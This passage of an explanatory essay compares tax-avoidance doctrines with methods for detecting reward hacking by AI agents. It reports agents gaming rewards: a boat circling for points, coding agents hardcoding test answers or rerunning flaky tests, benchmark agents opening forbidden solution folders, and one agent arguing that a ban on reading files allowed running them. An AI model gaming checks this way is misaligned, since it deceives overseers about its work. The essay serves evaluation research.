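It is harder to decide whether anything apart from the money has changed. Shortly before *Ramsay*, the House of Lords upheld an arrangement in *Plummer* that passed a capital sum through several hands and back to its starting point. The majority saw a real bargain in it, with advantages and risks on each side. In *Moodie* (1993), the House disallowed the deductions in a similar scheme. It refused to follow *Plummer* because the judges in that case had not considered the effect of self-cancelling schemes.

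### Separating the circle from the funding in *Frucor*

Sometimes only part of the money goes in a circle. In 2002, the food group Danone bought Frucor, a New Zealand drinks company, through a local holding company. The holding company borrowed part of the price from another Danone company, and a year later it still owed about NZ$144 million. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's judgment in *Frucor Suntory New Zealand Limited v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2022) describes how Deutsche Bank helped to replace this debt.

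The bank paid the holding company $204 million for a five-year convertible note, a loan that the lender can choose to have repaid in shares. The interest rate was 6.5%. At the same time, Danone's Singapore company, which already owned the whole of the holding company, paid the bank $149 million in advance for the shares that the bank would receive at the end. The $204 million can be divided according to where it came from and where it went:

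| Amount | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $60m | Deutsche Bank → holding company → Singapore company → Deutsche Bank | Back where it started |
| $89m | BNP Paribas → Singapore company → Deutsche Bank → holding company → Danone's lender | New capital from the parent |
| $55m | Deutsche Bank → holding company → Danone's lender | A real loan from Deutsche Bank |

Over five years, the holding company paid Deutsche Bank $66 million and deducted all of it as interest on a $204 million note. The court held that the company had, in substance, borrowed only $55 million, so $55 million of the payments repaid the loan and $11 million was interest. The parties had chosen the size of the note so that the interest on it would match the amount needed to pay off the smaller loan.

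The disallowed deductions were for money that actually left the holding company. The $60 million that circulated helped make the loan look nearly four times its real size, so that repayments could pass as interest. An investigator who looked only for payments that came back would have found the $60 million but might not have seen its purpose.

The High Court judge had also recognised that the money moved in a circle, but decided that this didn't matter. In his view, real money had moved, real liabilities had changed, and the aim was to increase the company's debt relative to its share capital. A four-to-one majority of the Supreme Court, however, found that the relevant debt had fallen from $144 million to $55 million, and that Danone's internal accounts had treated the loan as $55 million. The majority could find no plausible commercial reason for the structure apart from tax.

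The amount that counts as circular also depends on whether related companies are treated as one. If each company is counted separately, $60 million returned to its starting point. But the court said the whole $149 million was circular in economic substance if the holding company and its Singapore parent are treated as one group, because the group received it from the bank and paid it back. The High Court judge thought that tax law should treat each company separately. The Supreme Court agreed that this is the general rule, but said a court can still look at the wider arrangement when the issue is avoidance.

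### A circle around a real pipeline

The House of Lords' decision in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004) is the usual authority for the limits of the argument. Bord Gáis Éireann, the Irish state gas company, had built a pipeline to bring gas from Scotland to Ireland. On 31 December 1993, it sold the pipeline for about £91 million to Barclays Mercantile, a leasing company in the Barclays group, and leased it back for more than 30 years. The rent was to be about £6 million in 1996 and rise by 5% a year. Barclays Mercantile claimed capital allowances, which are tax deductions for the falling value of business equipment.

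The gas company was not free to spend the £91 million price. Taxation (2002) traced the money through a Jersey company called Deepstream to a Barclays company on the Isle of Man, and from there back to Barclays Bank, where it had started. Money would later move in the opposite direction to cover the rent. The special commissioners, who heard the case first, found that the series of transactions was pre-arranged and created only for a tax advantage. The judge who heard the first appeal also ruled against Barclays Mercantile. According to Taxation (2002), he accepted that leasing companies like to limit their risk, but thought that the money here had never left the network of agreements, so Barclays Mercantile had not really spent it on a pipeline.

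The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal. The case summary *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (HM Inspector of Taxes)* explains that the statute was concerned entirely with the lessor's acts and purposes. Barclays Mercantile was in the business of leasing, had paid for the pipeline and now owned it. How the seller was required to use the money made no difference. *Please, Re-Lease Me …!* (Miller, 2004) divides the transactions into two series, the first being the sale and leaseback. That division helps explain the result, because the sale transferred ownership of the pipeline, and ownership did not return with the money.

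The Lords held only that the circular flow of money was irrelevant to this particular claim. Britain had no general anti-avoidance rule at the time, so they had only to decide what the capital allowances statute required. They had reasoned similarly in *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments* (2001), where a company had paid overdue interest with money supplied by the lender. The company did this solely for the tax advantage, but it did owe the interest and the payment discharged the debt, so the deduction stood. A claim based on leased equipment also succeeded in *Canada Trustco*, even though the money circulated.

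Elimination therefore requires listing everything that might have changed, including ownership, legal obligations and long-term risk. The list would have been almost empty in *Knetsch*, but in *Barclays Mercantile* it would have included the ownership of a 208-kilometre undersea pipeline.

### Searching tax returns for rings

Tax authorities can look for circles automatically, especially where businesses report the sales they make to one another. Under a value-added tax, a business charges tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases and pays the difference to the tax authority. A ring of false sales can therefore cost its members little or no net tax. Suppose the rate is 10% and three dealers trade a consignment that doesn't exist. Elm sells it to Fir for 1,000,000, Fir sells it to Gorse for 1,010,000, and Gorse sells it back to Elm for 1,020,000. Fir and Gorse each owe 1,000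 of tax and Elm is due a refund of 2,000, so the ring reports sales of 3,030,000 and pays no net tax. Dealers can use such rings to hide a fraudulent invoice among many others, or to look bigger to a bank. This is evasion rather than avoidance, because the sales are fictitious, but the circular pattern is the same.

To find such rings, a program represents each dealer as a point and each sale as an arrow from seller to buyer. It follows the arrows, recording its path, and finds a ring when an arrow leads back to a dealer already on that path. *An Algorithmic Approach to Handle Circular Trading in Commercial Taxation System* (Mathews, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) models sales in this way and tests its algorithm on tax data from the Indian state of Telangana, including the transactions of a group already known to have traded in a circle. The test is good evidence that the method can analyse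 a known ring, but it does not establish how often the method would flag honest dealers.

Rings are common in honest trade. A steelmaker, for instance, may buy lorries from a manufacturer that uses its steel. The number of rings also grows quickly with the number of traders. If ten dealers all sold to one another, their sales would form more than 1.1 million different rings. A useful search has to be narrower, for example by looking for similar amounts that pass all the way round a ring within a few days.

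Circles are in one respect easier to find in an AI agent's action record than in flows of money. After every action, an evaluator can compute a fingerprint of the agent's files, a short code that changes whenever the contents change. If the same fingerprint appears twice with different ones in between, the agent changed the files and then put them back exactly as they were. Comparing the agent's score at the two points shows whether it gained anything on the way.

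### The boat that went in circles

The best-known loop in AI comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a post for OpenAI, Clark and Amodei (2016) described an agent they had trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward.

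The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more on average than human players. The timing is good evidence that the points explain the route, because a boat that was merely stuck would be unlikely to keep reaching the targets at the right moment.

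*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

### Rewards that cancel round a loop

Designers add such rewards because an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Adding rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, gives the agent hints. The difficulty is doing this without making it worthwhile for the agent to keep collecting those rewards for ever.

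Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was to give every situation, or state, a number called its potential, written Φ. A state closer to the goal would usually have a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. When γ is 1, delay costs nothing, and the extra reward is simply the rise or fall in potential. Over a loop through states A, B and C, the total is

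[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Similarly, a walker who returns to her front door has gone down exactly as far as she has gone up, whatever route she took.

Suppose an agent starts at A and can move only from A to B and from B to C. At C it can either return to A or finish the task, which earns 10. It has at most 30 moves. The designer adds some hints by guesswork, then replaces them with hints calculated from potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B, 4 at C and 0 at the finish:

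| Move | Hint by guesswork | Hint from potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | +1 | +1 |
| C back to A | −2 | −4 |
| C to finish | 0 | −4 |
| **One lap, A to A** | **+2** | **0** |
| **Direct route, including the 10 for finishing** | **14** | **10** |
| **Nine laps, then the direct route** | **32** | **10** |

With the guessed hints, each lap gives the agent a reward of 2 and brings it no closer to finishing. The best plan is to complete nine laps and then finish on the last three moves, for a total reward of 32. An evaluator who checked only the result would see a completed task, and the nine wasted laps would appear only in the action record. With hints from potentials, the laps neither add nor subtract reward, so a designer who wants a quick finish would still have to include a small penalty for each move.

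The result also holds when γ is less than 1, although a single lap may no longer add up to exactly zero. Over n moves, the discounted hints total γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(first state), which does not depend on the route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that hints of this form never change which behaviour is best. They also proved that for any other hint that depends on the agent's moves, there is some task in which the behaviour that is best with the hint added is no longer best at the original task.

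If a loop of actions earns a positive total reward without making progress, the reward is flawed, and a designer can show this from the table of rewards before training an agent. The condition about progress matters because some loops should earn a reward. A robot that delivers meals and returns to the kitchen, for example, should earn something on every round because it feeds somebody each time.

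The loop alone is not enough to establish why an agent repeats it. The agent may have learned to seek points, or something that usually brings points, such as the targets themselves. It may also be repeating a habit from training, or it may never have found the finish. The CoastRunners agent's timing makes some of these explanations less likely, but the timing would be the same whether the agent was pursuing points or targets.

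Circularity is weaker evidence of purpose in machines than in taxpayers. Inferring purpose from a circular payment assumes that people don't borrow $4,000,000 and hire lawyers for no reason, but an agent can repeat a useless command a hundred times because it has lost track of what it has already tried. A loop that brings no advantage is a sign of malfunction, and a loop is evidence of gaming only when the score rises while everything else stays the same.

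### Honest loops

Coding agents spend much of their time in loops, as human programmers do. An agent repairing the parking program from the earlier example might change a line, run the test, get 16 instead of 12, change another line and run the test again. The actions repeat, but the program is different each time. Even if the agent undoes an edit and returns to the same files, its knowledge has changed, because it has learned that the edit didn't work, and a fingerprint of the files can't show that.

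Suppose the developer awards a point whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent repairs the program and earns a point, then puts the fault back, repairs it again and earns another. After each loop the files are unchanged, the agent has learned nothing new, and only the score is different. This loop is about as close as an action record can come to the two loans in Ramsay. The developer could remove the incentive by deducting a point whenever a passing test starts to fail, which amounts to using the number of passing tests as the potential.

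| Loop | What has changed after a lap | Does the lap itself earn anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, test, edit again | The program, or knowledge of what fails | Only if the program improves |
| Repeat a failed download | Possibly the state of the network | No |
| Restore a fault and repair it again | Nothing except the score | Yes |
| Rerun an unreliable test on unchanged code | Knowledge of how often it fails | Possibly, if only a pass counts |

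Rerunning a test is the hardest of these to judge. Some tests pass or fail by chance, and running one 20 times is a sensible way to find out how unreliable it is. An agent trying to get a pass can also rerun the test, stopping at the first success. If the test passes half the time regardless of the code, five runs will produce at least one pass about 97% of the time. An evaluator would learn more from what the agent reports afterwards. An agent investigating the test would be expected to report the failures along with the pass. If it reports only the pass, it has used the repetition to get a result that a single run would often not have produced.

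## Steps with no function of their own and sequences fixed in advance

An arrangement can contain a pointless step even if no money moves in a circle. A family may set up a company just to hold shares before they go to a buyer, or a lender may receive funds one day only to pass them on the next. Courts identify such steps by asking what would have happened without them.

### Taking a step away

In the removal test, a court imagines the arrangement without the step and asks whether the parties would have ended up in the same commercial position, with the same assets, debts and risks. It then asks whether they would have owed the same tax.

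| Without the step | Tax is the same | Tax is different |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial result is the same** | Idle step | Inserted step |
| **Commercial result is different** | Ordinary step | Ordinary step with a tax consequence |

Only an inserted step, one that saves tax and has no other function, suggests a tax purpose. A firm that moves cash between two of its own accounts before paying a supplier has taken an idle step, which may be wasteful but saves no tax. Leasing vans instead of buying them may reduce a firm's tax, but it also changes who bears the loss if the vans wear out early.

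The tax comparison is usually easier than the commercial one because it needs only arithmetic. Tiley and Jensen (2006), in *The Control of Avoidance*, describe an American partnership regulation that makes the tax comparison an important factor in judging a series of transactions. Officials compare the total tax due if they recognise every step with the total due if they treat the steps as one. Whether the commercial result would have stayed the same is more often disputed.

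### A company that lasted six days

The removal test gives a clear result on the facts of *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend equal to their full value. But the statute did not tax shares that a company distributed as part of a "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a new company under the same control.

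On 18 September 1928, Gregory set up a company called Averill. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its shares to her. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory, who sold them immediately.

| | Direct dividend | Through Averill |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory's cash after the sale | $133,333.33 | $133,333.33 |
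| Monitor shares left in United Mortgage | None | None |
| Amount taxed | $133,333.33, as a dividend | $76,007.88, as a capital gain |

Without Averill, only the last row would have been different. Gregory argued that she had met every element of the definition. The court replied that Averill had never done any business, was never meant to, and had "no other function" than to convey the shares to her. It therefore found no reorganization of the kind the statute was meant to cover.

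The court put her motive aside and said that her wish to save tax would not have counted against her if the reorganization had been real. Strictly, it was deciding what the transaction was rather than why she had entered into it. But the same facts are good evidence of purpose, because Averill did nothing else, so the tax saving is the only explanation for its existence.

### The lender that could be skipped

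In *Del Commercial Properties v. Commissioner* (2001), the company in the middle was a lender. Olson, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, the US government's argument against a further appeal, trace the loan through a Canadian-owned group:

1. On 18 July 1990, the Royal Bank of Canada lent $18 million to Delcom Financial, a Canadian company in the group.
2. Delcom Financial lent $14 million of this to a Canadian subsidiary.
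3. The subsidiary invested about $14 million in a Cayman company, which invested it in a company in the Netherlands Antilles, which invested it in a Dutch company, Del BV.
4. On 19 July, Del BV lent $14 million to Del Commercial, which owned industrial property in the United States.

The United States normally taxed interest paid to foreign companies at 30%. Its treaty with Canada reduced the rate to 15%, and its treaty with the Netherlands reduced it to zero. Del Commercial, which was responsible for withholding the tax, withheld nothing.

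Without Del BV, Del Commercial would still have had its $14 million and would have had to repay it on the same terms. The interest rate and payment dates matched those of the bank's loan to Delcom Financial, and Del Commercial had guaranteed part of that loan and mortgaged its property to the bank. From July 1992, Del Commercial did stop sending its payments through Del BV. It paid Delcom Financial directly, and the loan continued as before.

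The appeals court for Washington, D.C., held that the loan had really come from the bank through Delcom Financial, so the 15% rate applied. Del Commercial owed $1,194,573 in tax and penalties. It had argued that the structure was meant to save Canadian tax, but it failed to prove this because it produced no Canadian tax returns.

The test also separates Del BV from the other companies in the chain. Without the Cayman company, the money could have gone straight to the Antilles company, and Del BV would still have been the lender. For American tax purposes, the Cayman company had no function and Del BV was the inserted step.

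### The two conditions in *Furniss v Dawson*

A planner might respond to *Gregory* by keeping the intermediate company alive. In *Furniss v Dawson*, the Dawson family wanted to sell the shares in their business to Wood Bastow. They first exchanged them for shares in a new company, Greenjacket, which then sold the business to Wood Bastow for cash. Greenjacket continued to exist after the sale and held the money.

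In Tiley and Jensen's simplified example of the scheme, the family's shares had cost 1 and were now worth 4. Tax law ignored the gain on an exchange of shares and treated Greenjacket as having acquired the business for its market value of 4. Greenjacket therefore made no gain when it sold the business for 4.

| | Direct sale | Through Greenjacket |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the business | Wood Bastow | Wood Bastow |
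| Holder of the cash | The Dawsons | Greenjacket, which the Dawsons own |
| Gain taxed at the time | 3 | 0 |
| Gain left for later, if the Dawsons sell Greenjacket | 0 | 3 |

The removal test doesn't give a clear answer here, because without Greenjacket the cash would have belonged to the family directly. The lower courts had tried to limit the *Ramsay* approach to schemes that cancelled themselves out. On that view, it didn't apply to the Dawsons' scheme because, in one lower-court judge's words, the scheme had "enduring legal consequences".

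In *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R. Dawson* (1984), all five judges in the House of Lords decided against the Dawsons. Lord Fraser said the parties had planned the two transactions as a single scheme, so the court should look at them together, as a sale by the Dawsons to Wood Bastow for cash.

The case summary *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson* quotes Lord Brightman's conditions for doing this. The transactions must form a pre-ordained series, and the series must contain a step with no business *purpose* apart from avoiding tax. He added that such a step could still have a business effect. Otherwise, Greenjacket's continued existence would have saved the scheme. The series as a whole may also have a legitimate commercial aim, as the Dawsons' sale did. In *Ramsay* and a later case about the Burmah oil company, by contrast, the transactions had no commercial purpose at all, according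 to extracts from the judgment published by Tax Management India.

Both conditions are necessary. Almost every company merger is a pre-arranged series, so that condition alone would cover far too many transactions. If a court instead ignored any step a taxpayer took for tax reasons, it might disregard a holding company that a family had set up ten years before anyone offered to buy the business.

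Tiley and Jensen note that the scheme would have been useless in the United States, where Greenjacket would have taken over the family's original cost of 1 and made a taxable gain of 3. Such a rule removes the advantage, so officials don't have to prove anyone's purpose.

### How certain the later steps must be

Four years later, the House of Lords had to decide what "pre-ordained" meant when the buyer was not yet certain. The owners of a company, called Q in the case summary *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen); Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments*, had been talking to a possible buyer, J. When talks resumed after a break, the owners exchanged their shares in Q for shares in another company, M. After further negotiation, M sold Q to J.

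By three to two, the judges declined to join the exchange to the sale. For the steps to count as one transaction, the majority required four things:

1. When the parties took the intermediate step, they had already arranged the series to produce a particular result.
2. The intermediate step had no purpose except to reduce tax.
3. At that time, there was no practical likelihood that the later events would not happen in the planned order.
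4. The planned events did happen.

The decision also covered Bowater's sale of land in five shares to Milton Pipes, and the company escaped the tax for the same reason. Lord Oliver, quoted in the case summary *Craven v White*, said that at the time of each intermediate transfer nobody could have predicted with certainty whether the property would be sold, who would end up with it, or on what terms.

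This protects people who prepare for an event that may never happen. It also favours those who plan early. A family that sets up its intermediate company while the buyer is still hesitating may keep the tax advantage, but one that does so for the same reason after the buyer has agreed terms will lose it.

*Craven* also suggested a way around *Furniss*, since a planner could add uncertainty deliberately. The parties in *Scottish Provident* (2004) did this with two offsetting options, both of which they would exercise unless the underlying bond fell below 90. *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v The Scottish Provident Institution*, a summary of the earlier hearing in Scotland, records that the parties expected a change in the tax treatment of options, that market forces had fixed the options' price and that there was a small risk of an overall loss.

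In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution*, the House of Lords disregarded the added risk. According to the case summary, Lord Nicholls said that a court should consider such a scheme as its makers intended it to operate and ignore the possibility that it might not work as planned.

The two decisions are consistent if the source of the uncertainty is what matters. In *Craven*, it came from a buyer who was free not to go ahead, and the owners would presumably have preferred to remove it. In *Scottish Provident*, its only use was to support an argument against the tax authority. But this distinction weakens pre-arrangement as independent evidence, because a court has to decide that the risk served no commercial purpose before it can treat the steps as certain, and by then it has already answered much of the question about purpose.

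The UK Supreme Court later dealt with a similar condition attached to shares. Restricted shares qualified for a tax exemption, so the bank UBS issued shares with a restriction that depended on whether the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, rose by a set amount within three weeks (Tax Journal, 2016). The court found the condition completely arbitrary. Hedging had also removed its economic effect, apart from an insignificant amount fixed in advance, and the court ignored the condition. In *Schofield v HMRC* (vLex), which concerned a scheme involving four options, a tribunal found that the steps were "cut and dried" from the outset and refused to consider the loss on one option separately from the rest.

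### The American tests

American courts use three tests to decide whether to treat several steps as one, but have no settled rule for choosing among them. Applying the tests to the two British cases shows how much the choice matters.

| Test | Question for the court | *Furniss* | *Craven* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | When the parties took the first step, was there a legal obligation to take the later ones? | Only if the sale was already binding | No |
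| End result | Did the parties intend from the start to reach the final result through these steps? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the first step have been pointless without the later ones? | Yes | Pointless without some sale, but perhaps not without this one |

The binding commitment test is the easiest to apply, because a court can read the contracts, but also the easiest to avoid, because the parties can agree on everything and sign the last contract only after the earlier steps are done. Under this test, the Dawsons would have kept their tax advantage if nobody was legally bound to complete the sale when they exchanged their shares.

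The end result test avoids this problem, but it requires evidence of what the parties intended at the start. Under the mutual interdependence test, a court can look mainly at the steps themselves and ask whether a sensible person would have taken the first one alone. This test is the closest of the three to the removal test, except that the court removes the later steps and asks whether the earlier one still serves a purpose.

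### Where the tests break down

The removal test can fail when steps work only in combination. Suppose a company sells a machine to an associate and buys it back the same day. If we remove only the repurchase, the associate owns the machine, so the repurchase seems to have a commercial function. If we remove only the sale, there is nothing to buy back. Each step passes the test, even though the two together achieve nothing except a tax result.

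Duplicated steps cause the opposite problem. If Del Commercial's loan had passed through two Dutch companies instead of one, removing either would have left the other as the lender and the tax at zero, so each would have seemed to have no function. The remedy is to remove steps in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of steps, reaching 1,023 for ten steps.

Planners can also give a step a small business use. Canellos (2001), in *A Tax Practitioner's Perspective on Substance, Form and Business Purpose*, writes that promoters of tax shelters often include an economic return calibrated to meet what they believe is the legal minimum. The commercial result then changes slightly if a court disregards the step.

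Courts can find it hard to say when such a use is large enough. Del Commercial relied on an earlier case in which Northern Indiana Public Service, an American utility, had borrowed through a subsidiary in the Netherlands Antilles. The subsidiary raised $70 million from outside investors and lent it to the utility at one percentage point more than it paid them, earning $700,000 a year, which it invested. The court accepted this as real business and ruled for the utility.

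Olson and colleagues argue that Del BV differed from the Antilles subsidiary because Del BV had no control over the money it passed on. This is a fair distinction, and the Antilles subsidiary, unlike Del BV, also dealt with unrelated lenders. But the distinction also suggests that a group in Del Commercial's position would do better next time to let the Dutch company keep a margin.

A more basic weakness of pre-arrangement is that honest businesses plan ahead too. Canellos describes a 1967 ruling by the American tax authority about a company that wanted to acquire a public utility. The utility had to remain in existence because it was regulated, and the buyer didn't want to share ownership with anyone who refused its offer. So it set up a subsidiary, gave it some of the buyer's shares and immediately merged it into the utility. The subsidiary disappeared, and the utility's owners received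 shares in the buyer, except for a small minority who objected and took cash.

The subsidiary was as short-lived as Averill, and the parties had planned every step. But without it, the owners who refused would have kept their shares, so removing it would have changed the commercial result. The tax authority nevertheless disregarded the subsidiary and treated the deal as a tax-free exchange of shares, which benefited the companies. Canellos thinks this ruling and others like it made trillions of dollars of corporate restructuring possible.

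He also believes that experienced professionals can usually tell a shelter from a real transaction. He says a shelter follows a script to a largely predictable financial outcome, while the outcome of a real business deal is open-ended. Although the merger's steps were fixed, it fits his description of a real deal because nobody knew whether the utility would prosper under its new owner.

### Undoing an edit

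With an AI agent, an evaluator can carry out the removal test instead of imagining it. The visible score corresponds to the tax result. For the commercial result, the evaluator needs a measure of the work's quality, such as tests the agent has never seen. She undoes one edit, runs both sets of tests again and compares the results.

The parking program charges 3 an hour instead of 4. The visible test checks a three-hour stay, and suppose four hidden tests check stays of other lengths. The table shows what would happen after three different edits, each from a separate run that the agent finished with the visible test passing.

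| Edit that the evaluator undoes | Visible test | Hidden tests passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special rule that charges 12 for a three-hour stay | Pass → fail | 0 → 0 | Changes only the score |
| A correction of the hourly rate from 3 to 4 | Pass → fail | 4 → 0 | Changes the score and the work |
| A clearer comment beside an already corrected rate | Pass → pass | 4 → 4 | Idle |

The special rule is the equivalent of Averill. The experiment's reliability depends on what the hidden tests cover, though. If the car park really had a special price for three-hour stays, a legitimate rule for it would produce the same pattern unless a hidden test covered that case. Undoing one edit can also stop the whole program from running, which doesn't show what the edit was for.

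Combined and trivial steps cause problems here too. If an agent makes two edits and either alone is enough to pass the visible test, undoing one leaves the score unchanged, so both seem to do nothing. An agent might also correct a spelling mistake in the same edit that adds the special rule. The evaluator can separate the two changes by undoing the smallest possible piece of the edit, which is easier with code than with a contract.

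Even a perfect result shows only what an edit does. If an agent has changed the expected charge in the test, undoing the edit gives the same result whether the agent was gaming the test or had misread the tariff.

### A folder that honest work does not need

An evaluator can also prepare the environment so that a suspicious step is easy to recognise. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used set of programming and system administration tasks. They added a folder to each task containing the reference solution and the tests used for scoring, as if someone had left them there by accident. A monitoring program recorded every time the agent read or changed one of these files, so nobody had to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

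They ran five agents on every task, once with no warning and once with each of four instructions. The vaguest told the agent to avoid any vulnerability that would let it solve the task in an unintended way. The others mentioned an information leak, told it not to open files containing solutions or tests, or told it not to read the folder. The figures give the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files:

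| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Leak mentioned | Solutions and tests forbidden | Folder forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues count every access as reward hacking. This is most convincing in the last two columns, where the agent had been told not to access the files. The case is weaker when there was no warning. The folder contained a note meant to discourage exploration, but its printed text only explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid opening them. A programmer starting on an unfamiliar project would probably look through its folders, and an agent may do the same. Under the vague warning, half of the first accesses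 came in the first quarter of the run, which fits routine exploration at least as well as a shortcut taken after honest attempts had failed. But agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, where a shortcut would be more useful.

The agent's next actions can help to distinguish these explanations. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that its solution matched the tests because it had read them, and offered to start again without them. In another, under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them, an argument similar to those made in tax cases.

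The rates are also a lower bound on gaming, because the test does not detect any other shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by contradicting the task's specification, the models gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they gamed at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but gamed ImpossibleBench least. How often a model opens a forbidden folder is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will take a different kind of shortcut.

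### Running the sequence again

Each agent attempted each task only once under each instruction, which is enough to estimate how common the behaviour is across tasks, but not how predictable it is on any one task. Claude Opus 5 accessed the files in 15 of its 86 completed runs with the vague warning. It might do so every time on those 15 tasks and never on the others, or it might have about a one in six chance of doing so on every task.

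Repeated runs can tell these apart, and they also provide a direct measure of pre-arrangement. In *Craven*, the judges wanted to know how likely the later steps were at the moment the taxpayer took the intermediate one, but they had only one history to examine. An evaluator can save the state of an agent and its files just after an early step, restart it many times from that point and count how often the final step follows:

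estimated probability of the final step = restarts that reach the final step ÷ all restarts

Suppose an agent copies the expected charges from the visible tests into a file and, twenty actions later, changes the parking program to look up its answers there. The copying is harmless in itself, as the Dawsons' exchange of shares would have been without the sale. If the evaluator restarts the agent 50 times from just after the copying, and 46 runs go on to make the change, the estimated probability that the change will follow is 92%. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

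That number needs a comparison, so the evaluator should also restart the agent from just before it copies the charges. If about 46 of 50 runs still end with a program that looks up its answers, that outcome was already likely and the copying did not determine it. If only five do, something at that step made the outcome more likely.

Even so, the agent may not have made the file as part of a plan, and may have used it simply because it was there. The evaluator can check this by giving an identical file to fresh copies of the agent that had no part in making it. If they use it just as often, the original agent was probably responding to the file's presence rather than carrying out a plan. Re-running, or resampling, is also limited in practice, because the evaluator needs the same version of the model and a faithful copy of its surroundings. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, only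 the provider may be able to restore everything the agent had in view.

A high probability that one step will follow another, like a repeating loop, is weaker evidence of purpose in an agent than in a taxpayer. A coding agent will run the tests after almost every edit, so a restart experiment would put the probability close to 100%, but this may only be a habit from training. As in *Furniss*, the evaluator also needs to find a step that has no use except to obtain the advantage.

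## Advantages out of proportion to the risk or work

Promoters of tax shelters often build in a small return, as Canellos noted, so a step can pass the removal test even if nobody would have taken it for that return alone. A court can respond by comparing the return with the tax saving. A company that expects to make $10,000 from a transaction and save $5 million in tax is unlikely to have entered into it for the $10,000.

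### The profit-to-benefit ratio

American courts compared tax advantages with potential gains before Congress put that comparison into a statute. In *Sheldon v. Commissioner*, a Treasury bill case described by the Society of Actuaries (2010), the Tax Court disallowed interest deductions because the potential gain was "infinitesimally nominal" compared with the deductions.

In 2010, Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine, which judges had developed, into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Preng, Webber and Vasquez explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* that the doctrine lets the government disregard a transaction that technically complies with the tax code but has no meaningful economic purpose apart from saving tax. A transaction passes only if, apart from federal income tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer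 has a substantial purpose for it. Wallace and Cozart, who drafted a New York State Bar Association report on the section, note that failure brings a 20% penalty, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction.

Section 7701(o)(2) applies to taxpayers who rely on the prospect of a profit. In the text reproduced by Steptoe, a law firm, that prospect counts only if the expected profit is "substantial in relation to" the expected tax benefit, with both converted to present values. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

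profit-to-benefit ratio = present value of reasonably expected pre-tax profit ÷ present value of expected net tax benefits

The section sets no minimum for the ratio of expected non-tax return to expected tax benefit, but Canada's 2024 provision treats a ratio below 1 as a sign that economic substance is lacking. Alder, the furniture maker, expected to lose 50,000 before tax and save 250,000 in tax, so its ratio was −0.2. If it had instead built a workshop with an expected profit of 500,000 and the same tax saving, the ratio would have been 2, and the expected profit alone could have explained the investment.

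### Colgate's three hundredths of a percentage point

In 1988, Colgate-Palmolive, the consumer goods company, made taxable capital gains of $104.7 million, largely by selling a subsidiary. In May 1989, the investment bank Merrill Lynch proposed a partnership that would generate losses to offset those gains. *ACM Partnership v. Comm* (Greenberg and McKee, 1998), which contains the opinions of two federal appeals judges, describes the arrangement. The partnership, ACM, started with $205 million. A company controlled by ABN, a Dutch bank, contributed 82.6% of it, Colgate 17.1% and Merrill Lynch the rest.

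On 2 November 1989, ACM put the money in a bank account that paid 8.75%. The next day it used the money to buy notes that paid 8.78% from Citicorp, an American bank. On 27 November, it sold $175 million of these notes for $140 million in cash and "LIBOR notes" worth about $34.4 million. The LIBOR notes promised quarterly payments for five years, and the size of each payment depended on LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for lending between banks.

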